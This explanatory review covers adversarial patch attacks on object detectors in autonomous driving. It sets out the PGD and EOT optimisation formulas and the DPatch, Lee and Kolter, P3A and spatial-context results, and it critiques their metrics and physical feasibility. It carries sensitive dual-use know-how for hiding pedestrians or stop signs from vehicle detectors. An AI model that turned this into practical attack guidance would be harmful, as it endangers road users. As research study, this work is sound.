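# Indirect and occlusion-based adversarial attacks on object detection in autonomous driving

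## How object detectors work and what makes an attack indirect

An object detector is a computer vision model that finds the objects in an image and gives each a position and a class, such as "car", "pedestrian" or "stop sign". Automated vehicles run detectors on their camera images to find other road users and traffic signs. An adversarial attack on a detector is a deliberate change to the scene, or to the image itself, that makes the model err. Most research has studied attackers who change the object they want the detector to miss, for example with stickers on a stop sign or a printed pattern on a pedestrian's clothes. In an indirect attack, the attacker changes something else in view and leaves that object unchanged. An occlusion-based attack uses something that partly covers the object or lies between it and the sensor.

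Li and Shafto (2024), in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, illustrate the indirect case with a thought experiment. A man puts a patterned sticker on a bench by the pavement, and a self-driving car then misses the stop sign and hits a pedestrian. When the police question him, he says the sticker is art. The stop sign is the target object, which the attacker wants the detector to miss, and the bench is the manipulated object, which he changes. The sticker is an adversarial patch, a confined pattern optimised to make a model err when the pattern is in view. Researchers call this a hiding attack because it aims to make an existing object go undetected.

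### From camera image to list of objects

The model receives a camera image as a grid of pixels, each represented by three numbers. The layers of a neural network turn this grid into coarser grids called features. Cells in the early layers respond to edges and colours, while those in later layers respond to shapes and parts of objects. Each output of the network depends on a region of the image called its receptive field, which usually extends well beyond the outline of any one object.

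The detector predicts many candidate boxes from the features. Each candidate has four coordinates, a class label and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Many detectors compute the confidence by multiplying an objectness score (whether the box contains any object) by a class score.

A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might hold an object, then classifies and refines them. According to *DPatch* (2018), an early paper on patches, Faster R-CNN generates about 20,000 regions for classification. One-stage detectors, such as SSD, RetinaNet and the YOLO family, save time by predicting boxes and classes across the whole feature grid in a single step. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe YOLO as the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry, but they develop it and so have an interest in promoting it.

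Two steps then shorten the detector's list of boxes. First, the detector drops every box whose confidence is below a threshold. Then non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes any other box that overlaps it too much. Suppose the detector has placed three boxes on a stop sign, with confidences of 0.92, 0.81 and 0.34, and the threshold is 0.5. The detector drops the 0.34 box. NMS keeps the 0.92 box and deletes the 0.81 box because they cover nearly the same area, which leaves one box for the sign.

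To hide an object, an attacker therefore has to push the score of every box on it below the threshold. If a pattern lowers only the best box on the sign, from 0.92 to 0.4, the 0.81 box no longer overlaps a higher-scoring one, so it survives NMS and the detector still reports the sign.

Some newer models work without NMS. Transformer detectors such as DETR learn to give one prediction per object, and YOLOv10 and YOLO26 do something similar with a second output branch. Jocher and colleagues note that most detectors built on convolutional networks still rely on NMS. Most models in the attack literature also rely on it.

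### How researchers count a miss

Scoring a detector requires a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes that coincide exactly have an IoU of 1, and sliding one sideways by half its width lowers the IoU to one third.

A prediction is a true positive if its class is right and its IoU with the annotated box exceeds a set value, often 0.5. Any other prediction is a false positive, and an annotated object without a correct prediction is a false negative. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. The average precision for one class is the area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds,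 and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these areas over the classes. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, Jocher and colleagues report 40.9 to 57.5 mAP for the different sizes of YOLO26, whereas the YOLOv3 model that Li and Shafto attacked reaches 33.7. This gap matters because many published attacks target older and weaker detectors.

An attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. It means little without the detection thresholds used to calculate it. Li and Shafto, for example, count an object as detected if a box of the right class reaches an IoU of 0.3 and a confidence of 0.3. They avoid mAP because it describes a whole dataset, while their attacker cares about one object. A stricter IoU requirement would count more attacks as successful for the same detector outputs.

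### How an attacker finds the pattern

Adversarial patterns look arbitrary to people because attackers generate them by optimisation rather than designing them by eye. The process is much like training the network, except that the attacker adjusts the image's pixels instead of the network's weights, which stay fixed.

The standard procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a general test of robustness. For a hiding attack, one step of it is

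xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y′)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, θ is the weights, and y′ is the output the attacker wants, which is the detector's normal list of objects without the stop sign. The loss L shrinks as the model's output approaches y′. Its gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise the loss, so the attacker moves each pixel by a small amount α in the opposite direction. The projection Π then brings the total change back within the allowed set. The attacker repeats these steps, often a hundred times or more, until the loss stops falling.

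The set of allowed changes describes what the attacker can do. Mądry and colleagues let every pixel change, but only by a tiny amount. A patch attacker may use any colour inside the patch but may not change anything outside it. Mathematically, direct and indirect attacks differ only in this set. The attack is direct if the patch lies on the sign and indirect if it lies on the bench, though the loss concerns the sign in both cases. The search for an indirect patch can make progress as long as the patch's pixels fall within the receptive field of the outputs that detect the sign and have some influence on those outputs.

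Mądry and colleagues restarted a gradient-based search from 100,000 random points for single images from two small classification datasets, and the final losses were similar. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much better solutions. They tested faint changes to small images on a classifier, so their findings may not hold for patches and detectors, and a failed patch search does not prove that a detector is safe.

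In its basic form, PGD is a white-box attack because it needs the model's gradients, which the attacker can compute only if he knows the model's internals. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) divides black-box attacks by what the attacker has to work with. He may be able to query the model many times and see its scores, or only its final decisions. Or he may optimise the pattern on a different model he has access to, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target model. Transfer is the realistic option for an attacker using a printed sheet against a stranger's car.

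A pattern optimised for one image tends to fail when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* with expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker minimises the average loss over many versions of the image, so that the pattern does not depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. At each step, the attacker samples new viewpoints, distances, lighting conditions, camera noise and printing errors, applies each of them to the pattern, and uses the average gradient to update it.

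They tested the idea with a 3D-printed turtle whose surface pattern was meant to make an image classifier label it "rifle". Across 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier labeled it "rifle" in 82% and "turtle" in 2%. A baseball patterned to be labeled "espresso" received that label in 59% of photographs. Patterns that had to work under a wider range of conditions required more visible changes.

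EOT works only as well as the transformations it uses, and many patch studies apply these to a flat image pasted into a photograph. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, compared this shortcut with photographs of physical patches in seven scenes. Pasting agreed with the photographs on whether the attack succeeded 93.54% of the time, compared with 99.30% for their own method, which embeds the patch in a 3D reconstruction of the scene. The errors from pasting were uneven, and in close views from a steep angle it could predict high success where the physical patch almost never worked. They also found that patches that succeed from the view they were made for often fail outside a narrow range of angles and distances.

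An indirect attack probably makes this problem worse. A sticker on a stop sign shrinks and tilts with the sign. If the pattern is on a bench instead, the bench and the sign are at different distances from the car, so their relative size and position in the image change as the car approaches, and the pattern has to work in all of those arrangements.

### A direct attack as the yardstick

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents P3A, a strong direct attack that aims to hide pedestrians from detectors by putting a patch on them. The attacker makes the patch using one surrogate detector and ordinary low-resolution photographs of people. The patch must then work on other detectors and on the sharper images in driving datasets, where pedestrians take up less of the picture.

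Earlier methods mostly lowered the scores of the best boxes. Cao and colleagues observed that this often leaves a loosely fitting box with moderate confidence, which survives NMS as described above. Their loss therefore multiplies each box's objectness, class score and IoU with the pedestrian's true box, and the optimisation lowers the largest product. They also place some of the training photographs in a larger empty frame to train the patch on people who fill only a small part of the image.

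The physical test used a patch printed on a sheet of A4 paper and fixed to the chest of a pedestrian who stood still and faced the camera. A car drove towards the pedestrian at about 7 km/h, from 20 metres away until contact, while a phone inside the car filmed at 30 frames per second. The detector (YOLO v4-tiny) missed the person continuously from under 4 metres until contact, a gap of 69 frames, or 2.30 seconds. Covering the chest with paper does not explain this, because the detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when a blank sheet was in the same place. Under the same set-up, the longest gaps for patches from three earlier methods were 0.17 to 0.40 seconds.

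The control and the comparison make this better evidence than many similar demonstrations. However, the test involved only one motionless pedestrian, approached at walking-to-jogging speed, and the detector ran on a phone recording. No automated driving system had to decide whether to brake, and such a system might have detected the person earlier in the approach. Cao and colleagues also say that they could not keep the background, light and exact positions fully constant between runs.

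The paper argues that mAP and the common attack success rate both overstate the danger, and this argument may matter more in the long run than its patch. It describes two ways this happens. A patch can split one good box into several poor ones, such as one on the head and one on the legs. None reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the true box, so the evaluation records a missed pedestrian and several false alarms. The detector may instead return a single box around the upper 40% of the body. Its IoU is 0.4, so the pedestrian again counts as missed. In both cases the detector has reported a person in roughly the right place, and a car should slow down.

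The proposed Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR) is the share of images with at least one hidden pedestrian, among those where the detector found someone before the attack. A pedestrian counts as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps the true box at all. The table shows how this measure changes the results for YOLO v3, averaged over eight datasets, with patches optimised on YOLO v2. Of the earlier methods compared, T-SEA has the lowest mAP and the highest attack success rate on this detector, but several others have a higher PASR.

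| Patch | mAP | Attack success rate | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.61% | 12.09% | 16.99% |
| T-SEA | 32.22% | 52.28% | 36.16% |
| P3A | 16.45% | 67.40% | 50.24% |

T-SEA severely degrades the detector as measured by mAP, but its PASR shows that about a third of the images contain a person fully hidden from the detector. A random-noise patch of the same size achieves nearly half that rate, and its PASR ranges from 16% to 23% across the eight detectors. A PASR below about 30% therefore comes mostly from covering people with any patch.

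The metric has weaknesses of its own. It counts a pedestrian as missed only if no predicted box overlaps them, but one missed pedestrian is enough for the whole image to count as a success, so a street scene with ten pedestrians gives an attack ten chances. This is presumably why the random patch has a *higher* PASR than attack success rate on seven of the eight detectors. Cao and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that one missed pedestrian is enough for a collision, and they cite a US rule on automatic emergency braking that, by their account, allows no failures. But the metric gives a pedestrian at the far end of the street the same weight as one in front of the bumper. It also rests on the premise that the car will react to any overlapping box, however small. This is plausible for a box around the upper body but much less so for a sliver at the edge, and they did not test it on a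 vehicle.

PASR has not become the standard measure. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) still use mAP to measure a direct attack in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, as does *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026). *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) uses the drop in objectness as its main measure and mAP as a cross-check, because thresholds, NMS and shifted boxes can all change mAP. Success rates from different papers are therefore rarely comparable, for both direct and indirect attacks.

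### Four positions for the manipulated thing

Attacks can be grouped by where what the attacker manipulates appears in the image relative to the target. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a defence, uses three classes (over, close and far). Adding a fourth helps distinguish between attacks that put something over the target.

| Position | Example with a stop sign | Type of attack |
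|---|---|---|
| On the target | Stickers on the face of the sign | Direct |
| Partly covering the target | An object that hangs in front of one corner of the sign, or a mark on the camera lens | Occlusion-based |
| Close to the target | A pattern on a board beside the sign | Indirect |
| Far from the target | A pattern on a bench down the pavement | Indirect |

A sticker on a sign and a card hanging in front of it can look exactly alike in a single photograph, but the card is a separate object at its own distance. It shifts across the sign as the camera moves, and the attacker never has to touch the sign. Both the sticker and the card cover part of the target, which removes evidence of it whatever pattern they carry. Zhu and colleagues therefore included plain patches as controls. YOLOv5 scored 53.75 mAP on COCO images with a white patch in the centre of every object, 58.89 with a grey patch,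 and 23.61 with their optimised pattern. Without such controls, researchers cannot tell how much of the effect comes from the pattern. A pattern beside the target avoids this problem because it leaves every pixel of the target visible.

Direct and indirect attacks differ most plainly in what the attacker must touch. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), one of the early direct attacks, used posters and stickers on the target object to hide it from YOLOv2 at distances of up to 30 feet (about 9 metres). This requires access to the object. A pedestrian must agree to wear a patch, and a traffic sign may be out of reach or watched by a camera. Anyone can get to the bench, which Li and Shafto count among the main attractions of the indirect approach.

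A pattern on a target hides only that target. In the test of P3A, a companion without a printed sheet would not have been hidden. A pattern elsewhere in the scene can in principle affect the detection of everything in view. *DPatch* reports that a region of 40 by 40 pixels could make a detector report the patch and ignore all other objects in the image. An attacker may not want this, because a car that suddenly detects nothing is easier to recognise as faulty than a car that misses one sign.

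Indirect attacks are also harder to notice. Road users and maintenance crews look at stop signs, so a strange pattern on one is likely to be noticed and removed. *Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers* (2024) describes an attack that for this reason keeps the pattern outside the target's bounding box, leaving the informative surface of the sign clean. A pattern on a bench can pass for decoration or advertising. Even if someone finds it after a crash, nothing about it shows that the sign was the target, so the person who put it there can deny the attack. Automatic defences also have a harder task, because they have to inspect an object's surroundings as well as the object.

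Placing the pattern away from the sign also makes the attack harder. The sign remains fully visible, so the pattern has to outweigh all the evidence that normally leads the detector to it. *Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers* calls the restriction to unimportant places a challenge in itself. The bench and the sign also have to stay in the picture together for the attack to keep working, and an approaching car's camera may lose sight of the bench well before the car reaches the stop line.

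## 2018 and 2019: the first patches that hide objects they do not touch

In 2017 researchers still disagreed about whether a printed pattern could fool an object detector, even with the pattern on the target. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested patterned stop signs from another group, which had designed them against a classifier used in place of a detector and given images already cropped to the sign. The signs did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN in their standard configurations. The paper argues that detectors are harder to fool because they search for their own bounding box and place it imprecisely, so a pattern has to work at many offsets as well as many sizes and angles.

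Researchers at Google described the first adversarial patch in the same year, and it was also aimed at classifiers. With the patch in view, a classifier labelled the whole image "toaster". *DPatch*, from Duke University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, reports that Faster R-CNN still recognised all the objects in a photograph with this patch pasted into it. A conspicuous pattern can take over a classifier's single answer for an image, but a detector gives a separate answer for each of thousands of regions, most of which do not contain the patch.

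### A patch meant to be the only object

DPatch was designed to draw the detector's candidate boxes to itself. If every box with a high score lies on the patch, none is left for the cars and pedestrians elsewhere in the image. The paper defines an untargeted and a targeted form:

Untargeted: P̂ = arg max_P E[ L(A(x, s, P); ŷ, B̂) ]

Targeted: P̂ = arg min_P E[ L(A(x, s, P); yₜ, Bₜ) ]

A(x, s, P) is the photograph x with the patch P pasted at position s, E is the average over photographs and positions, and L is the detector's training loss. The untargeted patch should make the predictions differ as much as possible from the true classes ŷ and boxes B̂. The targeted patch should make them match a false annotation, with a class yₜ the attacker chooses and a box Bₜ around the patch.

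The paper's training procedure does not quite follow the first formula. In both forms, the attacker replaces the true annotation with a single entry, the rectangle of the patch, and adjusts the patch until the detector's output matches this new annotation. The rectangle's label is a class such as "tv" in the targeted form and 0 in the untargeted form. The untargeted patch is therefore also optimised towards a false annotation, which turned out to be a weakness.

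The default patch was a 40-by-40-pixel square in the top left corner of the image, although several of the targeted tests used 20 by 20. The group tested it on Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 object classes. The table gives the reported mAP values.

| Detector | No patch | Untargeted patch | Targeted patch | Patch trained on the other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
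| Faster R-CNN | 75.10% | 2.90% | 0.98% | 1.72% |
| YOLO | 65.70% | 0% | 1.85% | 0.02% |

These figures are inconsistent. The paper's text gives 0 for the untargeted attack on Faster R-CNN, but the table gives 2.90. YOLO's mAP is printed as 0, but the 20 class values behind it average 3.4, and those behind the printed 0.98 average 1.44. The mAP still collapsed, but the abstract's claim that both detectors fell below 1% is too strong.

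The result also depended heavily on the target class. After 200,000 training iterations against Faster R-CNN, patches targeting "cow" and "tv" reduced mAP to 0.38% and 0.98%, while those targeting "bike" and "boat" reduced it to 24.72% and 33.50%. Patch size mattered much less, as enlarging the "cow" patch from 20 to 80 pixels a side only lowered mAP from 0.38% to 0.29%. When the patches were trained on COCO instead, mAP was 28.00% on Faster R-CNN and 24.34% on YOLO.

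The paper claims that the patch works wherever it is placed. Its evidence is that mAP was 25.14% with a "bike" patch in a fixed corner and 25.51% with one at random positions. Both numbers are averages over whole photographs, so they cannot show whether an object near the patch is more likely to disappear than one far from it.

To check whether the patch worked as intended, the group counted the detectors' candidate regions by location. YOLO's regions were spread over the whole grid without the patch, but with the patch in the corner they were concentrated in the two grid cells it occupied. This is consistent with the patch attracting the boxes, but it does not show that a printed patch could do the same.

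### Pixels that a camera could record

Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, pointed out a basic flaw in DPatch, whose training never clipped the patch to the range of colour values that a digital image can store. If that range is written as 0 to 1, the patch could contain values such as −3 or 7, which no printer can produce and no camera can record. In the PGD formula, DPatch left out the part of the projection Π that keeps the result a valid image.

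The flaw may also explain why, in the table, a patch trained on Faster R-CNN lowered YOLO's mAP to 0.02%, further than a patch trained on YOLO itself. Adversarial patterns usually work less well on models they were not trained on, but extreme input values could plausibly disrupt many networks whatever pattern they form. Neither paper tested this explanation.

Lee and Kolter's own patch solves a simpler problem:

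δ̂ = arg max_δ E[ J(h(A(δ, x, t)), y) ]

Here δ is the patch, h is the detector with its weights fixed, J is its training loss and y is the true annotation of photograph x. A pastes the patch into x after a random transformation t, and the average runs over photographs and transformations. The attacker looks for one patch that makes the detector as wrong as possible on all of them. Each update is a PGD step followed by clipping:

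δ ← clip₀,₁( δ + α · sign(∇J) )

The sign before α is positive because this attack raises the loss on the true annotation, whereas the hiding attack described earlier lowers the loss on a false one. The transformations, a modest form of EOT, tilt the patch by up to 5 degrees, rotate it in the image plane by up to 10 degrees, vary its brightness by a factor of 0.4 to 1.6, scale it to 80 to 120 pixels a side, and place it anywhere in an image of 416 by 416 pixels.

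As written, this objective is almost the same as DPatch's untargeted formula, but the attacker trains with a different annotation. Suppose the attacker adds a patch to a photograph of three cars. DPatch's false annotation lists one object, the patch, whose centre falls in a single cell of YOLO's grid. Once the detector reports an object there, most of the loss disappears. If the detector still reports the three cars, the loss penalises their objectness scores a little but not their boxes or classes, because the annotation contains nothing to compare them with. The optimisation can therefore reduce the loss substantially while the cars stay detected. With the true annotation, every grid cell that a car's box overlaps contributes to the loss, and the loss rises most when the detector finds none of the cars.

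Lee and Kolter only suspect this, but their observations support it. In their tests, YOLOv3 often detected DPatch with high confidence and still detected the other objects.

They compared the two methods on the COCO validation photographs, clipping both patches to valid colours and pasting them at random positions. A box counted as correct if its IoU was at least 0.5. The usual COCO measure also averages over stricter IoU thresholds, so the baselines here are higher than the 33.7 mAP given for YOLOv3 earlier.

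| Confidence threshold | No patch | DPatch, clipped | Lee and Kolter's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4% | 39.6% | 13.8% |
| 0.1 | 50.3% | 34.7% | 10.4% |
| 0.5 | 40.9% | 26.8% | 7.2% |

The last row is the most relevant to a running system, because 0.5 is YOLOv3's default threshold for real-time detection. At that threshold, Lee and Kolter's patch reduced mAP by 82% and DPatch reduced it by 34%. Lee and Kolter's conclusion describes a drop from 55.4 to a single-digit mAP, but this compares the baseline in the first row with a result in the last. Within each row, their patch reduced mAP from 55.4 to 13.8 in the first and from 40.9 to 7.2 in the last.

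DPatch did worse in the clipped test partly because that test also varied the patch's position, size, angle and brightness, which makes the task harder. In the unclipped test, the patch was always 120 pixels wide and in the top left corner. There, DPatch brought YOLOv3 down to 4.88% at the 0.5 threshold, and Lee and Kolter's method reached 0.05%.

A more serious problem for studying indirect attacks is that a randomly placed patch sometimes lands on an object. At 80 to 120 pixels a side, the patch fills 4% to 8% of the image, enough to cover many small objects completely. Some of the lost mAP must come from covered objects, but the results do not separate these from objects left in full view. Lee and Kolter say that clipped DPatch did only slightly better than a random image of the same kind. If so, covering alone could explain much of DPatch's effect, but the stronger patch's pattern would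 still account for most of the gap between 26.8% and 7.2%.

People retained the highest average precision of any class at the 0.5 threshold, at 23.06%, while cars did so at the two lower thresholds, at 30.18% and 34.69%. Neither patch was designed to hide a particular class, a task that Saha and colleagues took up soon afterwards.

### Objects lost and boxes added

A fall in mAP does not necessarily mean that objects have disappeared. If a detector finds all ten stop signs in a set of photographs with a confidence of 0.9, the average precision for the class is 100%. If a patch then hides five of the signs, recall cannot exceed 50%, so average precision drops to 50%.

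A different patch might leave all ten signs detected and add ten false stop signs with a confidence of 0.95. The false boxes rank above the true ones, so only half of the boxes are correct once all ten real signs have been counted. With the usual smoothing of the precision-recall curve, average precision is again 50%. A car would miss five signs in the first case, while in the second it would miss none but detect ten that do not exist. If the false boxes had a confidence of 0.6 instead, they would rank below every true box and average precision would stay at 100%.

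Some errors count as both missed objects and false alarms. *DPatch* shows a photograph of a bicycle in which YOLO, with the patch in view, reports a sofa and a person. The evaluation records a missed bicycle and two false alarms.

DPatch's targeted results are better evidence of missing objects than its untargeted ones, because average precision is calculated separately for each class. False "tv" boxes on the patch can lower the precision of the "tv" class but do not affect the other 19 classes. If the patch added only "tv" boxes, as the paper's examples suggest, average precision in the other classes must have collapsed because the detector missed those objects, mislabelled them or drew their boxes in the wrong place.

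Lee and Kolter's patch is harder to interpret. A detector's training loss penalises both missed objects and false boxes, so an attacker who maximises it can end up with either. They describe the effect as suppressing virtually all detected objects, but they report mAP and not recall. False boxes may also have contributed to their results. The optimised patch contains zebra stripes, and zebras had the lowest average precision of any class, 1.27% at the 0.001 threshold. False zebra detections on the patch in every photograph would produce this pattern, but failing to detect real zebras could too.

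The two effects can be built into an attack separately. Li, Bian and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors via Imperceptible Background Patches*, did this with faint changes to a few rectangles in the background. They kept the rectangles away from the objects, by at least a fifth of the longest side of the largest object's box. Their loss has three terms:

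- The first applies to boxes that fit a real object, and raises the score of the strongest wrong class until it overtakes the right one.
- The second pushes the position and size of those same boxes away from the correct values.
- The third applies to boxes that overlap a background rectangle and no real object, and raises their highest object score until the detector reports something there.

The first two terms remove true detections and the third adds false ones. An attacker can also choose the class of the false object, and Li and colleagues give the example of false pedestrians in front of an automated car. They tested the attack on 13 detectors, five two-stage and eight one-stage, and report severe damage to detection on COCO photographs.

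They attribute this to the detector's large receptive fields, which normally help detection because an object's surroundings carry information about it. When several objects are close together, their receptive fields overlap, so one rectangle can disturb them all.

This is good evidence that an attacker can disrupt detection without touching any object, and clearer evidence of this than Lee and Kolter's test, since the rectangles never cover a target. It is weaker evidence that the attack would work on real streets. The attack is white-box and computes new rectangles for each photograph. The changes are so faint that Li and colleagues had to amplify them 30 times to make them visible in print. Someone who can alter the image data inside a computer could use them, but ordinary printing errors and camera noise would probably erase them.

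### From the webcam to the signboard

Lee and Kolter then printed their patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a standard webcam in natural light while YOLOv3 ran on the video in real time. Objects that the patch did not cover disappeared from the detector's output. To their knowledge, this was the first physical demonstration of a patch that suppressed detections without overlapping the targets.

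The effect was weaker for objects farther away, which apparently means far from the patch rather than far from the camera. A patch at the side of the picture had to be enlarged before distant detections disappeared, and it failed against detections with high enough confidence. This qualifies the claim in *DPatch* that location makes no difference. The patch could suppress moving objects, but only while the patch itself stayed still.

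All of these limits matter on a road. Detectors tend to find a nearby pedestrian in good light with high confidence, and that is also the object a car most needs to find. A roadside patch moves across the camera image as the car approaches. It would also have to be large. An 80-pixel patch fills 19% of the width of a 416-pixel image. To fill the same share of the width for a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a board ten metres ahead would need to be about 2.2 metres wide.

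Lee and Kolter suggest that a well-crafted sign on the pavement could stop an automated vehicle from detecting any pedestrian, car or street sign, but their experiment does not come close to testing this. They demonstrated their patch on a webcam with a detector that is now outdated, and reported neither the number of trials nor a success rate. *DPatch* used even older versions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and its patch was tested only digitally. Neither study used a vehicle, a driving dataset or a system that tracks objects from one frame to the next.

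If a patch loses influence with distance, an obvious remedy is to put it right next to the target. Yi Huang, Adams Wai-Kin Kong and Kwok-Yan Lam tried this in two 2019 papers, *Attacking Object Detectors Without Changing the Target Object* and *Adversarial Signboard against Object Detector*. Huang's doctoral thesis, *Designing adversarial signals against three deep learning and non-deep learning methods* (2021), describes two patterns. The first is a border around the target that leaves every pixel inside it unchanged. It worked, but it made the target look strange to people. The second looks like a signboard and sits below the target, where it attracts less suspicion. The thesis abstract reports that both patterns fooled detectors digitally and physically, but it gives no success rates, so it is weak evidence of the signboard's reliability.

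The signboard has a geometric advantage over a patterned bench, because a board directly below a traffic sign keeps its size and position relative to the sign as the car approaches. But the attacker has to reach the sign's post, and a strange board there makes the target much more obvious than a bench would.

How far a pattern can be from its target also depends on the network's design. In the thesis, Huang studied detectors with a non-local block, a component that lets distant parts of the feature grid influence one another directly. Designers add these blocks to improve performance on various vision tasks, but Huang found that they also allowed long-range attacks. Some attacks made the detector miss a chosen category of object, and others made it report a category that was absent from the image.

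## 2019 to 2021: spatial context as the explanation

The YOLOv3 detector in Lee and Kolter's webcam test had no non-local blocks, yet their patch hid objects it did not touch. Its influence must have travelled through the network's ordinary layers. Researchers came to explain this by spatial context, the image content outside an object's box that influences how the detector classifies the object. On this account, the layers of a deep detector connect each prediction to a large part of the image, and training favors using those connections.

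### How far a pixel's influence reaches

A convolutional layer computes each cell of its output from a small window of the layer below, often three cells by three. After two such layers, a cell depends on a square of five by five pixels, and each further layer widens that square by two pixels. Layers that shrink the grid make the square grow faster, because each cell of a coarser grid covers more pixels. In a deep detector, the receptive field of one output, the area of pixels it depends on, can therefore cover the whole image. R-CNN, an early detector, avoided this by running the network separately on each candidate region. Its successors process the whole image once, which is much faster but lets pixels from elsewhere in the scene affect every prediction.

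Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that pixels in the middle of a receptive field matter far more than those at its edge. Take a single row of pixels and ten layers with filters three pixels wide, all with equal weights. One output then depends on 21 pixels. The middle pixel can reach it by 8,953 different routes through the layers, and the outermost pixel by only one. Plotted along the row, the number of routes forms a bell curve. For n layers with filters k pixels wide, its standard deviation is

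σ = √( n(k² − 1) / 12 )

In the example, σ is about 2.6 pixels. The full receptive field grows in proportion to n, but σ grows only with √n, so the influential part becomes a smaller share of the field as the network gets deeper. Luo and colleagues derived the same bell shape for random weights under simplifying assumptions, and their experimental results matched it.

They also measured the influential part, which they call the effective receptive field, in a network that labels street scenes pixel by pixel. The full receptive field was 505 pixels wide, while the effective one was about 100 pixels wide before training and about 150 afterwards. The context explanation would predict this widening, but a 150-pixel field around a pedestrian in the middle of a 416-pixel image would stop well short of the corners.

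This fits Lee and Kolter's observation that their patch weakened with distance, but it probably understates what an attacker can do. Luo and colleagues measured how an output responds to tiny changes in the input. An attacker can change a patch's pixels as much as the colour range allows and optimises them to exploit whatever weak connections exist.

### Why a detector uses the surroundings

A detector's training loss depends on whether its predictions are right, not on which pixels it used to make them. A grey blur is more likely to be a car on a road than on a lake, so a network that uses the surroundings makes fewer mistakes. Training therefore tends to produce networks that do so.

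Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, found that ordinary objects can disturb detections far away in the image without any optimisation. They pasted an elephant from one COCO photograph into another, which showed a living room. As they moved the elephant, the detector stopped detecting a cup and a book and relabelled a chair as a couch. In another picture, the detector labelled a cow's foot "remote" when the foot was near a television, apparently because it had learned to associate remotes with televisions.

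To measure how common such changes are, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 photographs in steps of five pixels. They matched the boxes detected before and after pasting, and counted a position as affected if the average overlap of the matched boxes fell below 0.5. They found that 20.6% of positions were affected. The figure was 4.5% when they excluded positions where the pasted object covered any of the original detections, so ordinary objects can affect detections they don't cover, but rarely do.

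NMS is an alternative explanation for some of these changes. If the pasted object partly covers a chair, the detector may drop the chair's box, so a box it had suppressed survives. That box may then suppress another one further away, and so on across the image. This chain is very unlikely to start when the pasted object covers nothing, so it does not account well for the remaining 4.5%.

Rosenfeld and colleagues think most of the effects come from feature interference, in which pixels outside the object affect the features the detector uses to classify it. In one test, YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". Blacking out everything outside the bounding box did not change the label, but also blacking out the pixels inside the box that were not part of the cat changed it to "cat". When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog". This is a single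 image, but context does not easily explain the last result, because dogs do not usually appear against random noise. It suggests that pixels outside a box can change a label without resembling any surroundings the network has learned.

### Hiding one class from the corner of the image

Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, designed an attack to exploit spatial context in YOLOv2. Each patch is meant to hide a single class, such as people, and is a 100-by-100-pixel square near the top left corner of a 416-by-416 image, or 5.8% of the area. For each of the 20 classes in Pascal VOC, they used only photographs in which no object of that class overlapped the patch. This avoids the covered targets that made Lee and Kolter's results hard to interpret.

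The optimisation for this "blindness" attack raises the classification error for the chosen class in grid cells that contain real objects of that class. It does not target the objectness score, because the goal is to remove true detections rather than add false ones.

Saha and colleagues changed the evaluation for the same reason. They removed every false box that overlapped the patch before computing mAP.

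With a separate patch for each photograph, mAP fell from 76.04% to 55.42%. A white patch in the same place left it at 76.33%, random noise at 76.20%, and out-of-context image content at 75.93%. The optimised pattern must therefore have caused almost all the drop.

They also made universal patches, one per class, optimising them on half of the photographs and testing them on the other half. These reduced mAP from 76.85% to 56.24%, so the attacker does not need to know the image in advance. The effect varied between classes. Average precision fell from 79.25% to 29.66% for aeroplanes, from 79.47% to 60.26% for cars and from 75.41% to 65.20% for people, but only from 77.39% to 77.12% for dining tables. The context explanation fits the result for aeroplanes, which usually appear against the sky, but it is not obvious why a detector would depend less on the chairs and plates that usually surround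 dining tables.

The patch had to be large to be effective. A universal patch of 75 by 75 pixels left mAP at 72.25%, and one of 50 by 50 pixels had almost no effect (76.47%). By the calculation used for Lee and Kolter's patch, a board ten metres ahead would have to be about 2.8 metres wide to match the 100-pixel version.

The group then tried universal patches on KITTI, a dataset of images taken from a car. Average precision fell from 59.0% to 31.8% for cars and from 51.7% to 34.2% for people. The patch hardly overlapped these objects, because it was in the top corner of the image and cars and people are near the ground.

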